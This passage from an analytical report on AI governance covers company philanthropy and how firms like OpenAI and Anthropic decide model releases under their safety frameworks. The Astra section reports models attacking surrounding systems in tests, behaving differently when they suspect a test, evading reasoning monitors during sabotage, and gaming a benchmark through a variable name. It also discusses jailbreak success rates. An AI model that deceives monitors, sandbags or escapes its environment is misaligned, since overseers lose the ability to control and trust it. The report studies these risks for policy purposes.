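
Its grants are much smaller. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. That percentage is slightly misleading, because the Foundation began the year with only $14 million and the restructuring came in late October. In March 2026 it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The Foundation has already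 done what it planned if "spend" means approving grants, but not if it means paying them.

OpenAI also announced in October 2025 that the OpenAI Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks. It gave no deadline, and at $1 billion a year, spending it all would take 25 years. The Foundation has since added a programme for civil society, and its recent projects include AI forecasting for small farmers.

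American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't classed as one, but at that rate it would have to distribute about $10 billion a year. One reason to wait is that a charity that made its first full-time hires in March could easily waste $10 billion. Another is that its shares will pay for more later if they rise in value. But Not For Private Gain points out that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is anywhere near right, money to help people prepare would do far more good now than in the 2040s. The Foundation also has nearly all its wealth in a single company, so a fall in OpenAI's value could wipe out the money for grants it had put off.

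The Foundation can also spend money on things OpenAI's business should pay for. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed company money. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have done the same, the Foundation's grant saved OpenAI's investors money without increasing the support for workers.

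### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic, which has no parent charity, announced a fund of its own a month before its stock market listing. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with another 2% "at the board's discretion for every 50% increase in the company's value" above a baseline. The Fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers affected by AI.

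The Fund holds 846,840,960 Anthropic shares, which were worth about $82 billion at the end of the first day of trading. Anthropic was then worth roughly $1.75 trillion, 5% of which is $87.5 billion. The Fund's shares were 5% of the total (counting options and similar rights) at the end of June, but Anthropic has issued more shares since.

The announcement can be read in two ways. If Anthropic measures every 50% step from the original baseline, the steps come at 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 times the baseline. A company worth four times its baseline would have passed all six, so the Fund could hold 5% + 6 × 2% = 17%. If each step starts from the one before, the steps come at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the baseline, and the next is above 5. The same company would have passed only three, so the Fund could hold 5% + 3 × 2% = 11%.

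The stock filing shows that 11% is the correct reading. *Five Percent, If* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes the terms, which require the share price to rise 50% above "the prior share price milestone" for each step, starting from the initial offering price. Anthropic sold those shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), so the first three milestones are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. The price must also close above a milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, which rules out any increase before about April 2027. At four times the offering price, Anthropic would be worth around $6 trillion, and the two readings would differ by about $360 billion.

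Even the 11% is a maximum, since the board may decide to add nothing. The board also decides what the Fund pays out and when, at least until it approves a separate governance structure, which Anthropic has promised to describe in the coming months. The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The filing allows the Fund's shares to be donated, transferred or "otherwise sold", and Token Runner found no minimum payout in it. Anthropic's original commitment was subject to stockholder approval, but the filing reports the contribution as complete without mentioning a vote.

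Anthropic chose this form because it wanted to be able to switch between kinds of giving. A charity would find it harder to invest in a business or pay large sums to people who are not poor, and both might be useful if AI disrupted a whole profession. But a charity can't return its assets to the company that gave them, and a state attorney general can intervene if it tries. Anthropic could get much of the same protection by giving the Fund independent directors and a binding rule that Anthropic can't take the shares back. Anthropic has promised not to use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, though the filing doesn't include this promise.

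### What the founders and employees have pledged

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees can also pledge shares, which the company matches, and about half do, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The matching programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. The company says these promises and the new fund together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

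About three quarters of that 20% therefore comes from the pledges and the match. It was worth about $260 billion on the first day of trading, and individual donors will have a great deal of influence over where it goes. A founder can choose a cause, wait thirty years or change his mind. A public pledge puts his reputation at stake, but a court would rarely enforce it unless a charity had relied on the money. Donors who want to bind themselves can transfer shares to a charity or to a donor-advised fund, where they can recommend grants but can't take the money back. Anthropic could make the 20% figure far more informative by publishing how much of it donors have already transferred.

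### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed a more binding promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), written at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. A company would sign a contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. It would sign before anyone knew who would build advanced AI first. The contract would measure profits as a share of world economic output. The table gives the proposal's illustrative schedule, with dollar amounts for a world economy of $120 trillion, about its present size.

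| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of profit in this band to give away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

The rates work like income tax bands. A company with $1 trillion in profit would owe 1% of the $880 billion that falls in the second band, or $8.8 billion. At $3 trillion, it would owe $10.8 billion for the second band and $360 billion for the third, about 12% of its total profit. Signing would cost even today's most profitable companies little or nothing at their current profits.

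O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that directors of an ordinary American company could lawfully sign. Delaware allows corporations to make donations, and its courts seldom overrule directors who are informed and have no personal stake in a decision. The company would also get benefits such as goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk of hostile legislation. In 1969 a Delaware court upheld a corporate gift as reasonable, guided by the limit on tax deductions for charity, which was then 5% of income. A 50% rate is far above any such limit, so a stockholder might sue once the money was due. The directors' best defence would be that they should be judged by the expected cost on the day they signed, when enormous profits were unlikely. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have an easier case because they have a duty to balance interests.

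Getting the company to pay may be harder. In *The Windfall Clause Has a Remedies Problem* (2022), John Bridge argued that a company with transformative AI might be too powerful for a court to compel. The company could also keep its reported profit low without breaking the contract, by spending its income on computing power or moving it to an affiliate. And a company that has promised billions to good causes may feel more justified in racing to win. Only the last objection might make the clause worse than no promise, but they all favour taking shares early over waiting for profits.

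No leading AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The arrangements they have adopted give more than the clause would at ordinary levels of profit and less at extreme ones. If a shareholder is entitled to a share of profits equal to its stake, Anthropic's 5% is worth more than the clause until annual profit reaches about $1.5 trillion, and an 11% stake is worth more until about $2.5 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% is worth more until profit reaches about $16 trillion, or 13% of today's world output. A company could combine the two approaches by giving a charity shares now and signing a clause that applies only to profits above levels like these.

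### Public funds and taxes

Governments can collect a share of the gains whether or not companies choose to share them. In 2021 Altman proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and distributing the proceeds to every American adult. A company worth $1.75 trillion would owe about $44 billion a year. Two years of this tax would equal Anthropic's one-off 5%. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI companies might pay 3% of their revenue to the government for redistribution. Taxing revenue avoids the problem of hidden profits but would hurt a struggling firm, because a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $1.5 billion even in a year when it made a loss.

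Two 2026 proposals would give the public a stake. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an American sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). OpenAI proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their equity. Not For Private Gain asks whose shares OpenAI would use. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner's stake would shrink slightly, and the OpenAI Foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If it used the Foundation's shares, the Foundation's stake would fall to 21% and other investors would lose nothing. For each $1 trillion that OpenAI is worth, the Foundation would lose $13 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second.

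Alaska shows that such a fund can last. The state has invested part of its oil income since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, though its politicians regularly fight over the amount. But just as Alaska pays only Alaskans, an American AI fund would presumably pay only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. A company can't fulfil a promise to everyone by paying tax in one country. Equal shares for everyone would also be small, since the $82 billion in Anthropic's Fund comes to about $10 for each person alive. Unless the Fund grows enormously, somebody will have to decide who needs the money most.

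### Workers, authors and neighbours

People who are harmed by AI or who supply what it is made from have a stronger claim to its gains than the general public. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. If all of it went to displaced workers at $10,000 each, it would reach 20,000 people.

The United States has tried a scheme that would suit some workers who lose jobs to AI. Until 2022, workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade and took worse-paid ones could receive half the difference in wages, up to $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that this wage insurance helped people return to work and roughly paid for itself through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits. An AI version would need a rule for who qualifies, because an employer may blame AI for layoffs it had planned anyway,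 or deny that AI played any part. Paying everyone who leaves a badly affected occupation would avoid arguing over each case. The scheme would also have to include freelancers such as translators, who lose clients one at a time and are never formally dismissed.

Authors have been paid mainly by suing. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, before lawyers' fees. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so it requires no permission or payment. The settlement therefore compensates authors only for piracy, and a novelist whose book Anthropic bought second-hand and scanned gets nothing, even though her work was just as useful.

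Some publishers have sold licences instead. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors half of a $5,000 fee for three years' use of a book in training. Licences let authors refuse, but they favour publishers with large catalogues and lawyers. Several European countries charge a levy on devices that can copy music or text and pass the money to creators through collecting societies. A similar levy on AI revenue could pay authors whose books were lawfully bought, though it would pay about the same rate for every book unless somebody measured each book's value to the model.

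Households near data centres may pay through their electricity bills. PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. Reserving power capacity for 2025–26 cost $14.7 billion, and PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to existing and expected data centres. That amount is about $140 per resident, though businesses pay part of it.

In early 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to pay their own way, which can mean paying only for the electricity they use or also covering the price increases they cause for others. Suppose a region uses 100 units of electricity at $50 each, and a data centre that needs 10 more pushes the price up to $55. The data centre pays $550 for its own power, but everyone else pays an extra $500 for the same electricity as before. Anthropic promised to cover such price increases, estimated with help from utilities and outside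 experts, as well as the cost of new connections to the grid. This is one of the better payment promises an AI company has made, because Anthropic identified who bears the cost and aims to restore what they lost. To make the promise testable, Anthropic would have to let a regulator make the estimate and refund customers by a fixed date.

### Is giving a substitute for good conduct?

Critics suspect that companies give money away so they can run their businesses like any others. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the for-profit company is the part that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain replies that spending alone doesn't fulfill the nonprofit's purpose, which includes overseeing the company. Donations also don't make up for failing to disclose risks to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s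 IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public.

Anthropic replies that it does most of its work for the mission inside the company, through safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits. Daniela Amodei, its president, told Fortune (2026) that philanthropy is built into how the founders think the company should be run. She was discussing Claude Corps, which pays fellows to work at nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal work also has commercial value. This is no reason to object to the work, but it makes the work weak evidence of sacrifice, because a company with no mission might also fund safety research to reassure its customers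 and offer discounts to win new ones.

The critics are right that money for one group doesn't excuse harm to another. A family whose child was hurt by a chatbot gains nothing from a grant for disease research. But the giving still matters, because the Fund is already about as large as the Gates Foundation's endowment, and better conduct alone would send no money to a farmer who never uses Claude.

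A subtler problem is that gifts of a company's own shares make the good causes depend on its share price. If two more months of safety testing would lower Anthropic's price by 5%, the Fund would lose about $4 billion, and a director who wanted to skip the tests could sincerely argue that the delay would hurt the poor. The 2% steps make this worse because they reward growth whatever its cause. Selling the Fund's shares gradually and holding other investments would weaken the director's argument and also protect the recipients if Anthropic failed.

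### A payout rule for Anthropic's Fund

Anthropic has yet to publish the Fund's governance, so it could still adopt a rule like this one:

> Every year from 2028, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund will pay out at least 5% of its average value over the previous year, in cash, to people and organisations that Anthropic does not control. At least half will go to people in low- and middle-income countries. Seven directors who neither work for Anthropic nor own its shares will choose the recipients. By 31 March of the following year, an outside auditor will publish the total and every payment over $100,000. If the Fund pays too little, Anthropic will transfer shares worth twice the shortfall to an independent charity, named in advance, within 60 days.

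At the first day's closing price, the Fund would owe about $4.1 billion a year. It could raise that by selling about 42 million shares, less than 4% of those sold in the listing, so the sales would be unlikely to disturb the market. Requiring cash prevents Anthropic from counting free use of Claude as payment, valued at a list price it sets. The double penalty matters because a company that only had to make up a late payment would lose little by delaying.

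If the share price halved just after the year ended, the same payment would take 10% of what remained, so the directors should probably be allowed to spread it over two years. A minimum payout may also push them to fund weak projects in December to meet the target. They would need something on which large sums can be spent with little preparation, and cash for poor households is a good candidate. In a trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of some 10,500 households, and Dennis Egger and colleagues estimated in 2022 that every dollar raised local output by about $2.50. At $1,000 each, half of the Fund's yearly payment would reach around two million households, before delivery costs.

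## How a company decides that a system is safe enough to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to write spam and fake news in bulk. It published the second version in May and the third in August, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. Two graduate students released a replica of the full model that August. In November OpenAI published the largest version, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave OpenAI time to learn, but the company had no written rule for what evidence would justify going ahead or stopping.

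Leading companies now publish their release rules as safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities require. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The main examples are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025).

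### Eight steps and who takes them

The three companies follow roughly the same steps. OpenAI gives the main role to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its policy. Google DeepMind is less specific about who does what.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the dangers | Safety Advisory Group approves the scenarios | Staff experts | Staff experts |
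| Test for capabilities | Staff, who report to the group | Staff experts | Staff, using early-warning tests |
| Compare with thresholds | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, subject to executive approval | Staff experts |
| Choose safeguards | Staff, who write a Safeguards Report | Staff experts | Staff, who write a response plan |
| Test the safeguards | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Staff, who write a safety case |
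| Judge the remaining risk | Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Sign off | Chief executive or a delegate | The same two people, and in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same body |
| Watch after release | Staff and automated monitors | Staff, who publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Staff, who update the safety case |

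OpenAI deliberately keeps its list of dangers short. It tracks a capability only if it can measure it and describe a plausible way it could lead to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible, and must not have been possible with the tools of 2021. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three fields currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one for automated research. None of the four covers hacking, although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

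To find out what a model can do, OpenAI gives it the best tools available and tests a version that refuses almost nothing, since an ordinary version might refuse a task it could easily perform. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find better methods. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, but the Safety Advisory Group makes a judgement on all the evidence and can order a longer investigation first. The group needs this freedom because tests can be faulty. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because early versions of a model had used the name of a variable to work out how many answers were correct.

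OpenAI has two thresholds in each field, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

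The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means, but gave no number. If the group accepted a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster for each release, a company that made 20 such releases a year for ten years would have an 18% chance of causing at least one disaster. Judging each release separately misses this cumulative risk, so a company should also limit the total risk from all its models.

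At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and may decide without them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can reverse that decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together. Both arrangements make clear who is responsible, but they give the decision to executives who must also worry about revenue and competitors.

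### Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached its framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company came to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

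OpenAI was already moving more slowly because of the Hugging Face incident. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August many Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI accepted these delays and the extra computing despite being in a close race, which is the best evidence that the framework influences what it does.

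On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, gives the details. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws during training. The more convincing evidence came from experiments in which experts could supervise Astra but not help it. The model broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours. When the experts noticed that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the usual defences, they had Astra adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. An outside laboratory, Irregular, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, so OpenAI could have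 argued for a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one.

OpenAI prepared for malicious users and for the model itself doing something nobody had authorised. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a difficult set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added software to block dangerous answers, restricted suspicious accounts, and initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

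OpenAI addressed the second danger with better training and with monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can stop its work. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Zero failures is encouraging, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests. As a rule of thumb, a model that passes 300 independent tests could still fail about once in every 100. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

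OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning, and it broke fewer rules overall. Still, OpenAI was adding a monitor that relies on readable reasoning to a model that had more control over what its reasoning reveals. The monitor also runs while the model works, so it may step in only after harm has occurred.

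OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the formal rating. By then, the Safety Advisory Group had made its recommendation and the company's leaders had judged the safeguards sufficient.

### The missing standard

OpenAI's April 2025 framework left the safeguards for Critical models to be specified later. Until then, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of any model at that level, and it expected to update the framework before any model got there. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities. By September 2026, Astra had a Critical rating and OpenAI still hadn't updated the framework. Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI was improvising safeguards as it needed them, though it gave the company some credit for promising a revision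 on 18 August.

OpenAI can answer that it listed stricter controls on the same day it announced the danger, stopped the work that fell short of them, and finished its safeguards before release. On this reading of the clause, OpenAI had specified what Critical models needed, so the halt could end almost as soon as it began. The reading is possible, but it lets OpenAI satisfy the clause by writing a list. The people who wrote the list also had a finished model waiting, and they decided both what standard the safeguards had to meet and whether they met it.

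OpenAI set no standard before releasing Astra, so nobody can say whether Astra met one, though the release may well have been the right decision. A standard written in 2025, when no launch depended on it, would have been much more credible than one written later. It would probably have been wrong in places, since nobody knew then how Astra would work, but OpenAI could have corrected it in public and explained each change.

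### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
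| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
| Models in internal use | Covered if they are a large advance or could pose a severe risk | Covered in some cases, where a model might evade oversight |
| Highest level of capability | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI withholds the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
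| Outside experts | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a launch warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Penalty for a breach | None under the framework itself | Fines under California law |

Not For Private Gain calls the second framework a watered-down version of the first. That is fair for the halt and for internal use, which matters a great deal after the Hugging Face incident. But the second framework also covers much smaller disasters than the first, and it brings back manipulation, a danger OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI admits that it is at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation, and it has set no risk levels for it.

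OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. That framework contains the company's strongest promises, but breaking them carries no fines. If a launch were running late, the company's lawyers would have good reason to insist on following the legal framework, which does carry fines, and much less reason to insist on following the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could remove that difference by copying the promise to halt development into the legal framework.

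### Why a threshold is not a verdict on benefit

A company that follows its framework perfectly has established only that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a new model helps criminals defraud ten million people of $300 each. The loss is $3 billion, far below the hundreds of billions that count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. The $1 billion limit in the other framework applies to a single incident, so millions of separate frauds might not reach it either. The model could pass every test and still leave the third parties in the earlier example of 300 people worse off.

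A threshold can also mislead because it measures a model's dangers and not its benefits, so a harmless model that nobody needs would pass easily. Astra crossed OpenAI's most serious threshold, yet the same ability helps defenders find flaws before criminals do. A Critical rating means that a model needs strong safeguards, but it doesn't measure how many hospitals the model could protect.

Companies have good reasons for limiting their frameworks to severe harm. If the Safety Advisory Group had to weigh lost jobs and better medical advice against the risk of an epidemic, large everyday benefits could outweigh a small chance of disaster, and the group might approve almost anything. Judging severe harm separately keeps enthusiasm about the product from influencing that judgment. But someone still needs to weigh the everyday benefits and harms, and OpenAI's framework doesn't assign that job to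 anyone.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why. This brings its framework closer to its mission than OpenAI's framework is to OpenAI's mission. But Anthropic doesn't specify whose benefits count, how to measure them or what to compare them with. It aims for benefits that "exceed their costs", which is the standard of the largest total benefit. It writes these reports every few months rather than for each release, though it publishes a separate risk analysis when a new model is significantly more capable.

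To judge the benefit of a release usefully, a company would compare releasing now with a realistic alternative, such as releasing two months later or to fewer people. For Astra, OpenAI could have estimated how many flaws defenders would repair during a two-month delay and how many they would miss because they lacked the model. OpenAI published a great deal about the risks of release but no such comparison.

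### When rivals don't follow

All three companies allow themselves to do less if their competitors do less. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that it might adopt some of its protections only if other developers provided similar ones.

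Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy on 24 February, saying this would improve it and make the company's decisions more transparent. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations by itself.

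Anthropic kept some promises about models able to automate AI research, but they depend on its rivals. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay such a model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is about as advanced as a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but it doesn't promise one.

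The argument for these clauses is that if a careful company stops alone, it may achieve nothing. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its influence on research and regulation. Anthropic openly makes this argument, which is reasonable. It also seems better to admit in advance that a promise has conditions than to break an unconditional one under pressure.

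The argument against rules that let a company lower its safeguards in response to a rival is that each company can use another's cuts to justify its own, so the least protective developer ends up setting the minimum for everyone. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the other developer limits this only slightly. If the rival blocks half of all attacks, OpenAI could go from blocking 99% to blocking 60% and still be the more protective of the two. The decision would then depend on OpenAI's own judgement that the change hadn't meaningfully increased the risk.

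If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI requires no additional approval before it lowers its safeguards, though its board committee could step in. OpenAI could easily add such a requirement.

### Comparing a model with risks already in the world

A company can also take existing risks into account without lowering its standards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers how much danger other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This is often sensible, because refusing to explain material found in standard chemistry textbooks hinders students without making anyone safer.

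A second model can add to the harm that a rival's model already makes possible. Imagine that 1,000 criminals try to misuse a rival's model, which stops half of them. The 500 who fail then try OpenAI's model. If it blocks 99% of them, five more succeed, for a total of 505. If OpenAI has weakened its safeguards so that they block only 60%, 200 succeed instead of five, for a total of 700. The increase would be smaller if the same people tended to fail with both models, but a company would have to show that they do.

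The date of the comparison also matters. If a company always compares a new model with the latest ones, each release can add a little danger without looking like a large step. Fifteen releases that each raise the risk by 5% would more than double it. OpenAI avoids this in its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a model gives with that from tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline for new kinds of weapons. But both also take current risks into account when they judge whether a release is acceptable. A company could guard against a gradual rise in risk by publishing comparisons with both a fixed earlier baseline and the latest models for each release.

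### How failure appears

A company rarely announces that it has broken its framework. The signs are usually smaller, and each may have an innocent explanation.

Late updates are the easiest to see. OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. By September 2026 the text was 17 months old and didn't mention OpenAI's restructuring or the board committee's power to halt a release, which the attorneys general had secured. OpenAI promised only to "potentially update" the text, so it may have reviewed it and decided to change nothing, in which case it could have said so publicly.

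Skipped or rushed tests are harder to detect because outsiders see only what a company publishes. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. A company may also drop a test for good reasons. Before Astra's release, OpenAI replaced two older cyber tests with harder ones because its models had mastered them. To tell whether a test was dropped for good reasons or improperly skipped, outsiders need a list of the required tests from before the launch.

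A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows what happens when the list is ambiguous. The model, released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims nobody gave it) before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting these safeguards and so breaking California law. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act alone for long periods. The framework mentions such models in its description of the risk but not in the requirement itself. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it gave this explanation after it had released the model.

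Companies also change their release standards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk" after safeguards. OpenAI dropped that limit in April 2025, and experts disagreed about whether the new framework was an improvement. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question didn't depend much on insiders stealing a model. That may be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had narrowed the standard a year earlier instead of just before a release.

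Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026. The latest change affects cases such as one where research would slow to half its usual pace without AI's help but continues at its usual pace with it. AI then accounts for half of all progress, but under the July wording the model doesn't cross the threshold because overall progress isn't speeding up. The change makes sense because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach while models are getting closer to it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a record of every change, since outsiders couldn't debate the changes without it.

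Some late changes don't favour the company. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its safety report to warn that observing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable. An earlier warning would have helped customers who decided to use Astra in the first week.

### A release rule that a company can fail

OpenAI has promised a new framework, and it could include a rule like this:

From March 2027, if a model has or may have reached a new capability threshold, OpenAI will publish the safeguards required at that level, and the score each must achieve, at least 30 days before releasing the model. During those 30 days, it may tighten these requirements but not loosen them. The chief executive will make the release decision and publish an estimate of who will gain and who will lose from releasing the model then instead of two months later. On release day, an outside auditor will publish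 the scores and confirm that every required test covered the final version of the model. If a test is missing or a score is too low, OpenAI will not release the model. If either problem is found after release, OpenAI will limit the model to vetted users within 72 hours. After six months, the auditor will compare the estimated gains and losses with the actual ones.

Astra would have failed this test. Even if OpenAI's announcement of 7 August counted as a list of safeguards, the release came three days too early, and the announcement contained no scores. OpenAI could have avoided any delay by publishing its requirements in 2025. The main purpose of the 30 days is to encourage companies to publish early, since a company that waits until its model is ready has to delay the release.

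OpenAI could still set the scores too low, but it would have to do so in public, before knowing exactly how the model would perform. Publishing the scores needn't help attackers as long as the test questions stay secret. The words "or may have" prevent the company from postponing an awkward rating until after the launch.

The weakest part of the rule is the estimate of gains and losses, which will often be wrong. OpenAI would break the rule if it published no estimate, but not if its estimate was poor, because punishing honest mistakes would encourage vague predictions. After several releases, people could see whether the company regularly overestimated the benefits or overlooked the same group of people who lost out.

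## Outside checks on the release decision

Before OpenAI released Astra, its own staff chose the safeguards, judged whether they were sufficient and approved the launch. Independent assessors, governments and the public could each have a say in such decisions. To be useful, they need to see the evidence, be free to reach conclusions the company dislikes, and be able to delay a release. In 2026 assessors saw a lot of evidence but had no power to stop a release. The American government did have that power, but published little about how it decides.

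### What assessors could see before release

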